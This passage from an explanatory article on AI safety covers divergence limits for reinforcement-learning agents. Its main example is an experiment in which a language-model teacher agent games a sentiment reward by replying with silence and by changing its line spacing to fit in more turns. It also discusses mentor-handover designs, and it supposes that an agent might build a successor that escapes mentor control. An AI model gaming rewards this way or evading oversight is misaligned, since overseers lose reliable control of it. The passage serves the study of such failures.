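Other measures of distance have their own problems. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any event. If developers limited it to 0.01, an agent could open the wrong valve 1% of the time even with a perfect copy of the operator as its base. Cohen and colleagues prove that only reward-maximizing actions gain probability under such a limit. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) describes a method by Laidlaw and colleagues that instead applies a χ² penalty to how often the agent reaches each combination of situation and action.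 In the valve example, raising a probability of 1 in a million to near certainty adds about a million to the χ² divergence but only 13.8 nats to the KL divergence. The χ² penalty therefore makes small leftover probabilities much harder to exploit, but it still compares the agent with the base policy, not the operator.

### The silent teacher

In 2024, Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument with Mixtral, an openly available language model. The agent played a teacher talking to a student, and untuned Mixtral wrote the student's lines. After each reply, a second program scored how positive the student sounded, from 0 to 1, and the agent received that score as reward. An episode ended after 256 tokens (words or pieces of words). Untuned Mixtral was also the base policy, and the agent's design limited its total divergence from that policy to either 10 or 20 nats per episode.

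With a budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, which scored a neutral 0.5, so the agent could collect many such rewards in a short space. It used much of its budget in the first few turns, after which the base model itself was likely to continue the silence. It also changed from double to single line spacing to fit in more turns. With 10 nats, it moved towards silence but couldn't make every reply empty.

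A language model, GPT-3.5, compared pairs of transcripts. The table shows how often it preferred the agent with the larger budget.

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 10 nats against the base model | 15.3% | 29.0% |
| 20 nats against the base model | 11.3% | 4.0% |
| 20 nats against 10 nats | 17.7% | 14.3% |

A budget of 10 nats is enough for the agent to always do something that the base model would do in about 1 in 22,000 episodes. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even 1 in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps answering with silence. If they are right, the base model overestimated how often teachers do this, and the agent exploited the error. When they lengthened the conversations without raising the total budget, empty responses were about as frequent as before with 10 nats and more frequent with 20. An agent's behavior can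 therefore change completely even when the divergence per token is low.

The experiment supports the claim that an optimizer can amplify simple behavior that the demonstrators would hardly ever show. It doesn't test whether the best way to earn reward tends to be simple, since silence is simple for other reasons. The evidence is also limited to one base model, one reward and seven training runs. Cohen and colleagues discarded one of those runs because its agent earned too little reward.

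### Removing the leftover probability

Cohen and colleagues propose using the querying imitator as the base policy. As long as the truth is in the top set, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the operator does, so a divergence limit relative to the imitator is at least as strict as the same limit relative to the operator. If the operator would never open the wrong valve, the agent can't open it under any finite divergence budget. This guarantee holds for the whole run with probability at least 1 − δ if α is below δw.

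But the agent may be unable to act without using many nats. In the earlier example, the lowest probabilities were 0.1 for venting and 0.1 for waiting, so an agent that had to choose between them would use at least 1.6 nats in that one step. Cohen and colleagues therefore let the agent decline to act, ideally by calling the operator. They know of no practical way to approximate the querying imitator. They consider a set of separately trained networks a possible start, but where catastrophes are possible, they are reluctant to endorse it without a strong argument that the set covers all the relevant hypotheses. They also accept that staying close to human behavior limits how far the agent can surpass it.

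*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) drops the penalty for leaving a base policy and instead makes the agent averse to novelty. The agent's real rewards are between 0 and 1, but its prior allows for a reward of −b, where b is large. As with Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent, some hypotheses predict the worst reward, here −b, forever after any new event. If the agent's expected value falls to −1 or below, a mentor takes over. Events that are new and simple to describe give the KL-limited agent its opportunity, but they make this agent hand over control.

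If b is at least 2^(K(E)+c), where c is a constant, the reward-seeking policy never triggers E before a mentor does. The expected number of safety handovers is at most

$$\frac{b}{1-\gamma}\,\ln\frac1w$$

where w is the prior weight of the true environment and γ is the factor by which the agent discounts each later reward. This grows with the logarithm of 1/w, unlike the imitator's fourth power. The expensive part is describing the event. With w = 2^-100, γ = 0.99 and a total of 10 bits for K(E) + c, the limit is 7.1 million handovers. With 20 bits it is 7.3 billion.

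The mentors also take over at random so that the agent can learn from them. With γ = 0.99, the theorem's schedule would put them in control about 70% of the time around step one million and 26% around step one billion. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent eventually does about as well as its best mentor at nearly all steps, but no computer can run the agent exactly. The agent also avoids beneficial events that no mentor has caused. It might build a successor that doesn't avoid novel events in the same way, and a mentor who then takes over from the original agent may be unable to stop the successor.
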